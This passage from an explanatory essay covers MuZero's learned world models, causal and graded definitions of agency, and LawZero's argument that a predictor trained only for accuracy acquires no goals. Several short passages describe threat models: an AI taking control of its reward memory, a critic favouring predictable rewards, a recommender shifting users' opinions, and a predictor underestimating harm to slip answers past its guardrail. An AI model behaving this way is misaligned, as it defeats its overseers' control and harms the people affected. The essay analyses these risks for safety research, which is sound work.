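Hamrick and colleagues also let trained agents plan with the real game simulator instead of the learned model. This raised scores by a median of only about two percentage points. In Ms. Pacman, however, the score more than doubled with 625 simulations, but the simulator revealed information that the screen didn't show, such as when the ghosts would become dangerous again.

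Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed even with the real simulator, so errors in the learned dynamics couldn't have been the only cause. They attributed the collapse to the value function, which was probably less accurate for positions that the agent's policy rarely reached.

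They then tested whether MuZero's lack of an observation loss explained these results. On Minipacman, Sokoban and the three physics tasks, they added a loss for predicting future observations. Early learning was faster on every task except Humanoid, but final scores hardly changed and search played the same role as before. On Acrobot, however, the agent that used search only for targets earned reward only with the added loss, which suggests that the original model was missing something the agent needed.

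### How accurate the model is

High scores don't show that a model is accurate, because the policy network may account for most of the agent's performance. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues therefore measured the model's predictions directly. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart in Cart Pole, 30 to land a spacecraft in a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. (The paper's settings list only ten random seeds for Breakout.) They saved each agent at several points in training.

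For a sequence of $H$ actions, they compared the discounted rewards in the real environment with the rewards $\hat{r}$ that the model predicted:

$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k \hat{r}_{t+k}\right|$$

This measure leaves out the value network, so it tests only the representation and dynamics functions. To get the error for a policy, He and colleagues averaged the differences over the action sequences the policy would produce, then took the absolute value of the average. Overestimates and underestimates could therefore cancel out, as value equivalence allows.

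The first test used each agent's own policy, which had collected its training data. The models' errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew as the horizon approached the number of steps the agents had trained on, which was ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy they should have predicted best.

He and colleagues next tried every action sequence of a fixed length, eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them, and the model's error was larger for the less likely ones. This pattern seemed to become clearer later in training, possibly because the agents' behaviour had become more predictable.

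Many unlikely sequences are bad play that a planner may not need to predict well, but it must recognize play that is better than the agent's current play. He and colleagues tested this by using the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. If a model can't predict that a better policy will earn more, searching further with it won't help the agent find that policy. The pattern was weaker in Breakout over five steps, but over 50 steps it was clearer across the three environments, and the errors were much larger.

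The last test measured how much these errors hurt planning. He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates with rewards from random play inside the model, so that planning depended more on the model. They compared search guided by the policy prior with search that started from equal probabilities for all actions. Without the policy prior, search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior and enough simulations, search beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search with the real environment's dynamics. In Breakout, it never beat the policy network.

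The policy prior saves time, and it can also reduce the model's errors on imagined paths. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that it did so by keeping the search closer to the agent's usual actions. They suggest that MuZero may succeed less because it finds new plans with the model than because training the model improves the policy and value networks.

The full MuZero, including its value network, played substantially better with search than without it on all three tasks, though He et al. point out that the value network may account for part of the improvement. Hamrick et al. found only small gains from search at evaluation, but they used different tasks and training set-ups, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

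### Loss or data?

The errors on unlikely actions could come from the loss or the data. MuZero's loss doesn't require the model to predict observations, so the model may never learn the regularities that would help it with unfamiliar actions. But the training data also contains few examples of actions the agent rarely takes. A model trained for predictive accuracy might make the same errors if its data had the same gaps.

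He and colleagues didn't train a likelihood-based model on the same data, so their experiments can't separate the two causes. They left the comparison with other losses to future work, but hypothesized that predicting observations, or keeping predicted hidden states consistent with encoded ones, might help a model generalize from little data.

A researcher could run a controlled test by training two models on the same saved recordings from one agent. One model would use MuZero's loss, and the other would learn to predict observations and rewards by maximum likelihood. The researcher would then compare the two models' reward predictions for the same unlikely actions. Similar errors would suggest that the data caused them, while a clear advantage for the likelihood-trained model would suggest that MuZero's loss did.

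Hamrick and colleagues' test of an observation loss doesn't settle the question, because they added that loss to MuZero's instead of replacing MuZero's, and each agent collected its own data. Even the Acrobot result is ambiguous, because an agent that learns to earn reward also starts to visit different situations and so collects different data.

### What the hidden states contain

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) examined the hidden states directly in *Visualizing MuZero Models*. They trained MuZero on MountainCar, where the true state is just the car's position and speed. They projected the model's four-number hidden states into three dimensions and compared them with a grid of true states.

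MuZero had largely recovered the grid, although no loss trained it to do so. But the grid was bent, and some parts were stretched or compressed. Some true states differ only slightly in position and speed but have very different values, because the car needs a long run-up to get from one to the other. The hidden states for these were far apart, while those for states with similar values were grouped together. In MountainCar, states that the car can quickly reach from one another also tend to have similar values, so we can't tell from the picture whether reachability or value produced the grouping.

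De Vries and colleagues also traced the same successful drive through the hidden space in two ways. They first encoded every real observation with the representation function, then encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics function to compute the later hidden states. The two paths separated and often ended up in different regions. MuZero's loss allows this because it compares only the outputs computed from the hidden states.

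The mismatch did not necessarily lead to bad decisions. De Vries and colleagues let agents see the real state only once every several steps, so they had to rely on the model in between. In a single run of each version, every version still solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps. One version, trained with an extra loss that pulled the predicted hidden states towards the encoded ones, could go 200 steps without a new observation. These agents were following their own policies, so the result is compatible with He and colleagues' finding that models do worse on other policies.

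In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, with an added decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. Because they trained the decoder together with the rest of MuZero, the decoder's loss also pushed the hidden states to contain the information needed to reconstruct the picture. Their results therefore show what MuZero's hidden states can contain when trained this way, and an unmodified MuZero might keep less.

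The added loss did not seriously harm play. The agent's Go rating was 1,089 with it and 1,000 without it, and its Breakout score was 359 with it and 383 without it. The decoded boards from recent games were accurate. The Atari pictures had mostly correct outlines, but the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry and the ball in Breakout was missing. An agent that plays Breakout well presumably tracks the ball, so the hidden state may contain its position in a form that the decoder didn't recover. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's loss.

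The weight of the decoder's loss mattered more for Breakout than for Go. Go boards were clear at every weight Guei and colleagues tried, apart from a few misplaced stones at the lower weights. Most Breakout pictures were wrong until the weight reached about 25, and adding a loss for consistent hidden states made them much clearer. The readable Breakout pictures are therefore weak evidence about what MuZero's own loss would preserve.

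Predicted pictures became less accurate as MuZero predicted further ahead. In the board games, they still broadly matched the real game, even when the model received only the opening position and the moves. In the Atari games, they stayed close to the real game for the five steps used in training and then diverged from it. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search used thousands of simulations per move.

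MuZero's search averages many value estimates, which reduces the effect of small errors. In Go, the average over 15 imagined steps was much more accurate than a single estimate, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

Guei and colleagues also decoded the positions inside a Gomoku search. The decoded boards were clear for legal positions but blurry when a stone had been placed on an occupied point or moves had continued after the end of the game. In one imagined line, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the model's predicted value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the predicted values remained accurate for about ten moves past the end. MuZero's training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the model learned to preserve the result even when the decoded board was blurry.

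## What it means for an objective to shape a model

A value-equivalent model of Four Rooms could include impossible diagonal moves, because those moves didn't change the values it had to get right. MuZero's policy network could play Atari games well without any search. Both results depend on the objective, but the first is a gap in what the model represents and the second is an ability to act. A model can depend on its objective in four ways: omission, lean, a stored policy and steering. It can have one of these without the others, and only steering makes the model itself an agent.

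### Omission, lean, stored policy and steering

A value-equivalent model can leave out, or get wrong, whatever its objective doesn't need. The market model of the bus, for example, gives the first passenger the correct value even though it is wrong about nearly every trip.

A lean is a systematic error in a direction that the objective determines. When errors on rainy days counted double, the best forecast for a grey morning moved from 0.6 to 0.75. This change loses no information. Doubling the weight turns a probability $p$ into $q = 2p/(1+p)$, so anyone who knows about the doubling can recover the original 0.6 using $p = q/(2-q)$.

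A stored policy is a policy or value estimate inside the model that would produce purposeful behaviour if someone connected the model to motors or controls that carry out its outputs. MuZero's policy network is an example, because it would only have to be connected to a game controller to play.

A model steers when its outputs depend on the effects they have. Suppose a city trains its daily rain forecaster to keep as many people dry as possible. When the probability of rain is 0.6, the forecaster learns to publish 0.9, because more people then carry umbrellas. Later, people start to ignore any forecast above 0.8 as alarmist. After retraining, the forecaster publishes 0.8 for the same probability of rain. A forecaster trained with errors on rainy days counted double would publish 0.75 both times, and one trained for accuracy would publish 0.6 both times.

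### A test by retraining

A researcher can test whether an objective shapes a model by changing the objective, retraining and comparing the two models. They should compare the models' predictions on a fixed list of questions, because two networks with different parameters can compute the same function. Training starts from random parameters, so even two runs with the same objective differ slightly, and the researcher needs a few repeats to know how much difference to ignore.

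The test needs two versions. In the first, the researcher holds the data fixed and changes only the objective in the loss, which isolates the objective's effect through the loss. In the second, the selector can also gather new data under the new objective, which adds the objective's effect through the data.

Suppose a model predicts the chance of a soaking for someone who walks under a grey sky without an umbrella. It starts from one imaginary soaking and one imaginary dry walk, so with no data it predicts 0.5. The careful commuter would count soakings double in the loss but has no records of such walks. The commuter who doesn't mind rain counts all errors equally and has 50 records, 30 of them soakings. Combining each loss with each set of records gives four models:

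| Loss | Careful commuter's records | Other commuter's records |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log loss | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Soakings count double | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Changing the loss moves the prediction from 0.60 to 0.74 on the other commuter's records but has no effect on the careful commuter's, which contain no soakings to double. A fixed-data test can therefore miss the loss route if the data lack the cases where it matters.

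With plain log loss, switching to the careful commuter's records lowers the prediction from 0.60 to 0.50, even though the loss doesn't include anyone's dislike of rain. If the careful commuter's objective enters through both the loss and the records, the prediction again falls to 0.50, although the doubled loss would have raised it. The two routes can work against each other, so a single before-and-after comparison may understate the effect of each.

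An objective can also appear in the loss without affecting the model's predictions of what happens next. This happens with Grimm and colleagues' loss when its policies and functions are enough to single out the true model. The loss formula can show how an objective might shape a model, but we have to examine the model itself to test whether it does.

### The routes as a causal diagram

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second while everything else stays fixed. The three routes are:

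- loss route: objective → loss → model
- data route: objective → selector → observations → model
- feedback route: model → outputs → world → later observations, or a later choice among models → next model

The world also has its own arrow to the observations, which is how a model learns anything true.

The data and feedback routes are easy to confuse because both change the observations a model trains on. In the data route, the objective affects only which observations are collected, as when the careful commuter's umbrella determines which walks are recorded but doesn't affect the rain. A traffic forecast that sends drivers onto another road is an example of the feedback route, because it changes the traffic that next year's model trains on. MuZero's predictions guide its moves and so help determine its training data, but they don't change the rules of Go, so this influence follows the data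 route.

A selector that acts on a model's outputs can bring an objective into the feedback route. So can a developer who deploys several versions of a model and keeps the one that earned the most money, even if every version trained on the same data with plain log loss. Consequence-invariance, as Bengio and colleagues define it, therefore also rules out choosing between saved versions by their errors after deployment.

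To extend the retraining test to influence through training data, the researcher deploys the model, lets the world respond, trains a successor on the results, and repeats the whole sequence with another objective. Freezing the dataset keeps new data and feedback out of that training run, but the dataset still reflects whatever objective guided the person who compiled it. Bengio and colleagues require data that nobody has curated adversarially, and they do not analyze attacks through data selection.

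### A causal definition of agents

The retraining test changes the objective, but a test for steering has to change what the model's outputs cause. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any valve, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

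In the main example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. Ice makes it slip the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%, so the mouse learns to go right. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left and gives the mouse time to learn, it learns to go left.

Kenton and colleagues represent this by adding a second node for every variable, called its mechanism, which is the rule for how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is the mouse's policy, and the mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice. A variable is a decision if its mechanism responds to a change in some later mechanism and stops responding once the experimenter cuts the variable off from everything it affects.

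The same method identifies the goal. If the experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The mouse still adapts to the rule for getting cheese even when the cheese leads to nothing else, so the cheese is the goal.

By this definition, whether a system is an agent often depends on whether its training counts as part of it. If a thermostat's heater were changed to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, but the thermostat alone isn't. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces usually isn't, because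 it no longer adapts. MuZero in training is therefore an agent that steers its games, while the finished network has a stored policy.

The definition awkwardly counts predictors as agents while they are being trained. Kenton and colleagues apply it to an actor-critic system, in which a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's score is $-(R-Y)^2$, where $R$ is the actual reward and $Y$ is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. Although this score measures only accuracy, their method labels the critic's output a decision and the score its utility, because the critic adapts when the source of the reward changes and would stop adapting if its output no longer affected its score. By the same reasoning, a model being trained to forecast rain is an agent whose goal is a low log loss.

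That label is too broad to settle whether a predictor is safe, so it is more useful to apply the test to one variable at a time. A rain forecaster trained for accuracy adapts to improve its score, but it doesn't adapt when people change how they react to forecasts, so it isn't steering whether people get wet. The actor-critic case is more concerning because the critic's predictions also determine which action the actor takes. In principle, a critic could improve its score by favouring actions whose rewards are easy to predict.

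The method's results also depend on which variables the diagram includes. If the diagram leaves out an agent's real utility but includes the causes of that utility, the method labels those causes as utilities.

### A graded measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility $U$ than by guessing at random. For a single decision with $n$ options, their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

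$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(d\mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $d$ its choice and $s$ what it observes. The comparison policy $\pi_\beta$ pursues $U$ with a competence set by $\beta$. It chooses at random when $\beta$ is 0 and almost always takes the best option when $\beta$ is large. Maximising over $\beta$ finds the competence that best fits the behaviour, so a clumsy agent still counts as pursuing its goal to some degree.

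Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy predicts the mouse's choices with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero whenever the system can't affect the utility. A rain forecaster therefore has no goal-directedness towards rain, however accurate it is. But MEG depends only on the behaviour a system shows, so it can be high when that behaviour serves a goal only by coincidence. Suppose a forecaster trained for accuracy issues a warning whenever the probability of rain is above 0.5, and the commuter takes an umbrella exactly when there is a warning. The forecaster warns on grey mornings and not on clear ones, which happens to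 be the best possible policy for the commuter's points. Its MEG for those points is therefore 0.69, the same as for a forecaster trained to earn them.

Changing the objective would make the two forecasters behave differently. If the penalty for carrying the umbrella were 7 points instead of 1, the best policy would be never to warn, since going without one loses only 6 points on an average grey morning. After retraining, the forecaster trained for points would stop issuing warnings, while the one trained for accuracy would continue. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that measuring behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

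"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also fairly criticizes the earlier definition because its method needs someone to label which variables are mechanisms. The same mouse counts as an agent with the labels but not without them. MEG doesn't need the labels, but someone must still choose which variables to measure goal-directedness towards. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal very little.

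### Four hard cases

The four kinds of dependence should be able to classify systems that a simple division into agents and predictors can't.

| System | Omission | Lean | Stored policy or value | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with double weight on one class | No | Yes | No | No |
| Network that grades chess moves from recorded games | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Value-equivalent model fitted to someone else's records | Yes | Possibly | Yes | No |
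| Accurate model that predicts agents | No | No | Yes, other people's | No |

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Doubling the weight of a class also breaks a symmetry, but the classifier's output doesn't depend on what happens after someone reads it, so the classifier favors a class without steering events toward it. Reading the loss won't always reveal this preference, because a developer can put it in the data instead. Adding one copy of every rainy-day record and training with plain log loss produces exactly the same model as doubling the weight of those records.

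The chess network is a harder case. Fornasiere and colleagues call a chess engine goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. Suppose a developer uses log loss to train a network on a database of human games. For each move, the network predicts the probability that the player who made it went on to win, so it is an accuracy-trained predictor. But if a few lines of code play the move with the highest predicted probability, the result is a chess player. It would be strange if the network became an agent just because its classifications were now treated as moves.

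The network has a stored value estimate from the start because the developer chose to have it predict wins. Training it to predict draws instead would give different grades, so the objective has shaped the model even though the loss rewards only accuracy. But the network doesn't steer games toward a win. Its training database is fixed, so its grades would be the same whether people played the top-rated moves or avoided them. If the network instead played games using its own grades and learned from the results, its training would adapt to the effects of its outputs, and the network together with its training would be an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense. The two versions might play almost identical chess, so the distinction would matter little to an opponent. It matters more for a system with wider effects, where training on results could reward a false grade.

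The third case is a value-equivalent model that never acts during training. Suppose a delivery firm buys another company's driving records, which include a reward for each fast delivery, and fits a MuZero-style model to them. Rescoring the same trips by fuel use would change the model, so the loss route is open. The data route is also open, but the objective that shapes the model through it is the other company's. If that company paid its drivers for speed, the records contain few slow, economical trips, and changing the loss won't add any. There is no feedback route, because the model's outputs haven't affected any driving. The model doesn't steer, because the firm could change what those outputs will cause, retrain on the same records and get the same model.

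A planner attached to a world model may adapt to the effects of its own actions, as Kenton and colleagues show with a recommendation system. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly fit such a user model to past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, those clicks would be different, and so would the user model and the recommender's policy. The recommender therefore still adapts to the way it influences people. This only requires the user model to be accurate about the past.

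The last case is an accurate model of a world that contains agents. If someone asks it what a chess champion would play in some position, it predicts a strong move, which anyone can then play. It must contain something that works like the champion's policy, and it may contain something similar for fraudsters and generals. No retraining test on the selector's objective would detect these policies, because they come from the people in the data. Bengio and colleagues are right that predicting an agent differs from being one, since a correct prediction of a liar's next statement is not a lie. But people who query the model can still use the policies it contains. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a language model often imitates an agent when it is sampled in a context that sets a goal, and they suggest barring questions about what agents would do when the public uses Scientist AI.

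### The model and the system

The two parts of an actor-critic system can together pursue something that neither pursues alone. The critic's score depends on its accuracy, and the actor follows the critic's advice. Kenton and colleagues credit a warning about such systems to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Merging the two parts into one node corrects this, because the diagram then shows a single agent that tries to influence the reward.

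A predictor with no objective in it can do most of the computation in a system, but Bengio and colleagues concede that the predictor and a selector together can be an agent. Their design puts any agency the system needs into the surrounding code, called the scaffold, where people can inspect it.

A predictor that is accurate for many objectives, like the true model of the bus, makes this combination easier because it is useful to any selector, including one with a harmful objective. A value-equivalent model is less useful to a selector with a harmful objective, but only because it is less useful to almost every selector.

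Keeping the objective separate from the world model still lets people read and replace it. In the commuter's system, the objective is a short list of points. If the commuter buys a waterproof coat and changes the penalty for a soaking from 10 points to 1, the expected penalty for leaving the umbrella at home on a grey morning falls to 0.6, and the selector leaves it at home the next day without retraining. In MuZero, a new scoring rule would leave the reward, value and policy predictions out of date until the developer retrained them.

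However, replacing the list leaves the model's training data unchanged. Suppose the careful commuter's coat lets in some water, so a soaking now costs 1.8 points. The true probability of 0.6 gives an expected cost of 1.08, so carrying the umbrella, which costs 1 point, is still the better choice. But the model trained on the careful commuter's records predicts 0.5, which gives an expected cost of 0.9, so the selector leaves the umbrella at home. The choice is wrong even though the new objective is exactly what the commuter wrote down, because the old objective determined which walks the model learned from.

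## The argument that a predictor trained only for accuracy learns no goals

The careful commuter's model had no preference for staying dry, even though the commuter's dislike of rain had shaped its data. Bengio and colleagues at LawZero want to show something similar for a far more capable system. In work published in June 2026 and revised in July, they argue that training for accuracy alone is very unlikely to produce a predictor that gives false answers to bring about a particular outcome.

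Bengio and colleagues trace unwanted goals to two kinds of training. A language model trained to continue human text learns to imitate people, and people have goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's outputs for their effects, such as winning a reader's approval. In their 2025 proposal, they compared reinforcement learning to training a bear cub by giving it fish. The cub does tricks for fish, but the grown bear can take the fish without doing any. Similarly, an AI that understands that its reward is a number in a computer's memory could get more reward by taking control of that memory than by doing its job.

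LawZero's alternative rests on four premises:

- The prior and the dataset alone determine the probabilities that training aims for.
- The training signal never depends on what happens when someone uses the predictions.
- Dangerous predictors are rare among predictors with about the same loss.
- Training does not make them much more common.

The first two describe the target of training and what training rewards. The last two are about predictors that haven't reached that target, and no real predictor has.

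### A target that leaves nothing to choose

Scientist AI's Predictor answers questions of the form "how likely is $y$, given $x$?", where $x$ and $y$ are statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ observations. $P_0$ is the prior, which gives a probability to every possible explanation of the world before the system sees any data.

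Suppose the commuter starts with two equally likely theories. Rain follows 60% of grey mornings under the first theory and 20% under the second. After three grey mornings followed by rain, the first theory has a probability of $0.6^3/(0.6^3+0.2^3) = 0.964$. The probability of rain on the next grey morning is $0.964 \times 0.6 + 0.036 \times 0.2$, or about 0.586. Anyone with the same prior and three records must get this number, whatever weather they want.

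Requirement 3.34 of the paper makes this posterior the only target. The loss $J$ must be zero for a predictor that matches $P_n$ on every query and positive for every other predictor. A loss that counted errors on rainy days twice would break this requirement, because the posterior would no longer be the best forecast. The requirement does not specify which loss to use. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for so large a system, so a practical loss has to target it indirectly.

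Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports this posterior. An honest predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or a poor prior.

### Claims as evidence

If the dataset were ordinary text, the most accurate predictor would closely imitate the people who wrote it. To avoid this, LawZero rewrites every record as either a factual observation or a communication act, a step called contextualization. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said what, when and where. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society made that claim in 2025.

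Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text claiming that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on it would become more likely to repeat the claim. A model trained on contextualized records would mostly learn more about the people making the claim, because a record that someone said the Earth is flat is true even though the claim is false.

People's goals then help to explain what they write. Suppose half of all umbrellas are waterproof, and a seller advertises one that "never leaks". Sellers with a waterproof umbrella always say this, and sellers with a leaky one say it 80% of the time because they want the sale. The advertisement therefore raises the probability that the umbrella is waterproof only from 0.5 to $0.5/(0.5+0.4)$, or about 0.56. The Predictor has to model the seller's wish to sell, but nothing trains it to write the advertisement.

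The dataset will contain few direct facts about most subjects, so the Predictor needs another way to learn what "the umbrella is waterproof" means. A second network, the Explainer, generates unobserved statements that might explain a record. When someone claims $x$, the Explainer must include the statement "$x$ is true". The Predictor assigns that statement a probability, and training adjusts it according to how well the statement helps explain what people said and measured.

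Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. It isn't obvious how to sort records into factual statements and communication acts. In its plain-language account, LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, but under the paper's definition, a journal article reporting this is a communication act. Bengio and colleagues leave some of these decisions to the designers.

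The meaning of the factual statements could also drift. The Predictor might treat "$x$ is true" as "most experts would say $x$", which would fit much of the same data. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the research programme, Bengio (2025) gave this drift as his answer when an audience member asked which part might prove hardest. He said he had arguments against it but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested tests. The 2026 paper relies on a statement's many connections to keep its meaning fixed, because the same words have to fit measurements, translations and contradictions. It describes this as an assumption to test.

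The argument also requires the Predictor to start from random parameters. LawZero's short-term plan in 2025 was to fine-tune an existing frontier model as a guardrail, a filter that blocks risky outputs. Such a model would already have learned to imitate people, so the argument would not apply to it.

### A training signal without consequences

The second premise is consequence-invariance, which Bengio and colleagues state in two ways. Under the informal version, Requirement 3.36, the loss, the rule for updating the parameters and the rule for choosing among saved versions may not reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of the realized, predicted or desired consequences of deploying its answers. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, training may penalize it for forecasting a flood badly, but not because its answer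 caused a flood.

The formal version, Requirement 5.4, uses symmetry. For example, a marker might move one step left or right along a line each minute, with people reacting to a published forecast of its next move. If the forecast gives a move right a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, their reactions make that the true probability, so every forecast in that range is accurate. One forecaster could keep the marker near +5 by forecasting that a move right is more likely whenever the marker is below +5 and a move left is more likely whenever it is above. A mirror-image forecaster could keep it near −5.

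Both are equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A developer who wanted the marker at +5 might add a small bonus for the first, and the formal requirement rules this out. Let $\sigma$ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping left and right, and let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor $Q$ after the same rearrangement. Then

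$$J(\sigma Q) = J(Q), \qquad \Pr(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') = \Pr(Q \to Q')$$

where $\Pr(Q \to Q')$ is the probability that one training update turns $Q$ into $Q'$. The loss must treat the two forecasters alike, and so must each update.

The exact posterior also has this symmetry. A predictor with the symmetry can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides, but it could steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say that the formal requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal requirement needs more work.

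They suggest one way to meet the informal requirement, which is to split the loss into a part about the past and a part about future consequences. A stop-gradient, an instruction that blocks a loss from changing the parameters upstream of a chosen point, would keep errors about the future from altering beliefs about the past. They have not yet analysed whether this meets the formal requirement.

Another requirement lets the designers' concerns influence training. Bengio and colleagues want a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm, as the designers define it. The target for each question is still the posterior, but a network with limited capacity will be more accurate on the questions it trains on more often. A different definition of harm could therefore produce a different Predictor. This is objective shaping by omission, even though nothing rewards the Predictor for preventing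 harm.

### Which parts of MuZero break the rule

MuZero trains on its own games. Its outputs helped choose the moves, so the recorded rewards and results are effects of those outputs. This breaks Bengio and colleagues' rule that the effects of a Predictor's answers must not enter its own training run.

Now suppose a developer trains the same networks on a fixed set of games between other players. The reward loss is then acceptable, because it only measures how well the network predicts a reward another player received. Predicting who won a recorded game of Go is acceptable for the same reason.

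In Atari games, the value target also includes the search's estimate of what will happen after ten steps, which makes this case harder to judge. The loss scores accuracy and doesn't reward the network for expecting more points. But the estimate comes mostly from branches the search explored because they seemed likely to score well, so a different scoring rule would change which futures the network learns to predict. Fornasiere and colleagues say that consequence-invariance excludes objectives that optimize for anticipated future performance, "as in model-based planning", which suggests that it excludes this target too.

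The argument clearly doesn't apply to MuZero's policy target, which trains the network to favour the moves that the search visited most. The search visits a move more when its predicted consequences are better. This holds even if the recorded games are kept fixed, because rerunning the search on them with the point awarded for losing would train the network to lose.

| MuZero's training target | On its own games | On other players' fixed games |
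|---|---|---|
| Reward | Breaks the rule | Allowed |
| Final result of a board game | Breaks the rule | Allowed |
| Search's estimate of later value | Breaks the rule | Probably breaks it |
| Search's visits to each move | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |

Consequence-invariance rules out training a model to steer outcomes, but it allows the model to store knowledge that someone else could use to steer them. A network that grades chess moves from a fixed database therefore meets the condition, although a few lines of code can turn it into a chess player.

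### The safety bound

In the introduction on LawZero's website, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the Predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. In the July revision they wrote that it "is given no stake". The second wording is more careful, because developers can control what they reward, but a trained network might still have a stake they didn't give it.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as a path between two safe points, a random network and the posterior. Neither has coherent goals, but a network might acquire some during training. The safety theorem is meant to bound the probability of this.

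The argument assumes that a guardrail stands between the Predictor and its users. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding code uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of some harmful event $H$, compared with releasing nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm, so the code withholds the answer.

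A dangerous Predictor is therefore one that gets harmful answers past its own guardrail by underestimating the harm. Bengio and colleagues measure the danger in log-odds, $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$:

$$a_H(Q) = \max\big(0,\ \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{guarded release}) - \operatorname{logit} P_n(H \mid \text{no release})\big)$$

If deploying the Predictor would raise the chance of $H$ from 0.001 to 0.002, $a_H$ is 0.69. The Predictor is dangerous if $a_H$ exceeds a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$ that the designers choose.

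The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into bands with about the same loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band under random initialization, before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can multiply that fraction within a band (Requirement 5.23). At every step of training,

$$\text{probability of a dangerous Predictor} \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

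Here is an example with invented numbers, in which training multiplies the dangerous fraction in each band by at most 20:

| Loss band | Dangerous before training, per million | Dangerous after training, per million, at most | Share of trained Predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 40 | 0% |
| Middle | 5 | 100 | 10% |
| Low | 1 | 20 | 90% |

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is 5 in a million and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 20, so the bound is 100 in a million. Averaging over the bands gives a tighter bound of $0.1 \times 100 + 0.9 \times 20 = 28$ in a million. The proof takes the same average but uses the worst band's value for every band.

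Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is simple algebra once Requirement 5.23 holds. The requirement is only that some finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists, which is always true when the number of bands is finite. In the example, a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of one million must work, because no fraction can exceed 1. But the bound would then be 5, which does not constrain a probability. The safety case therefore depends on how small the two numbers are.

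### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

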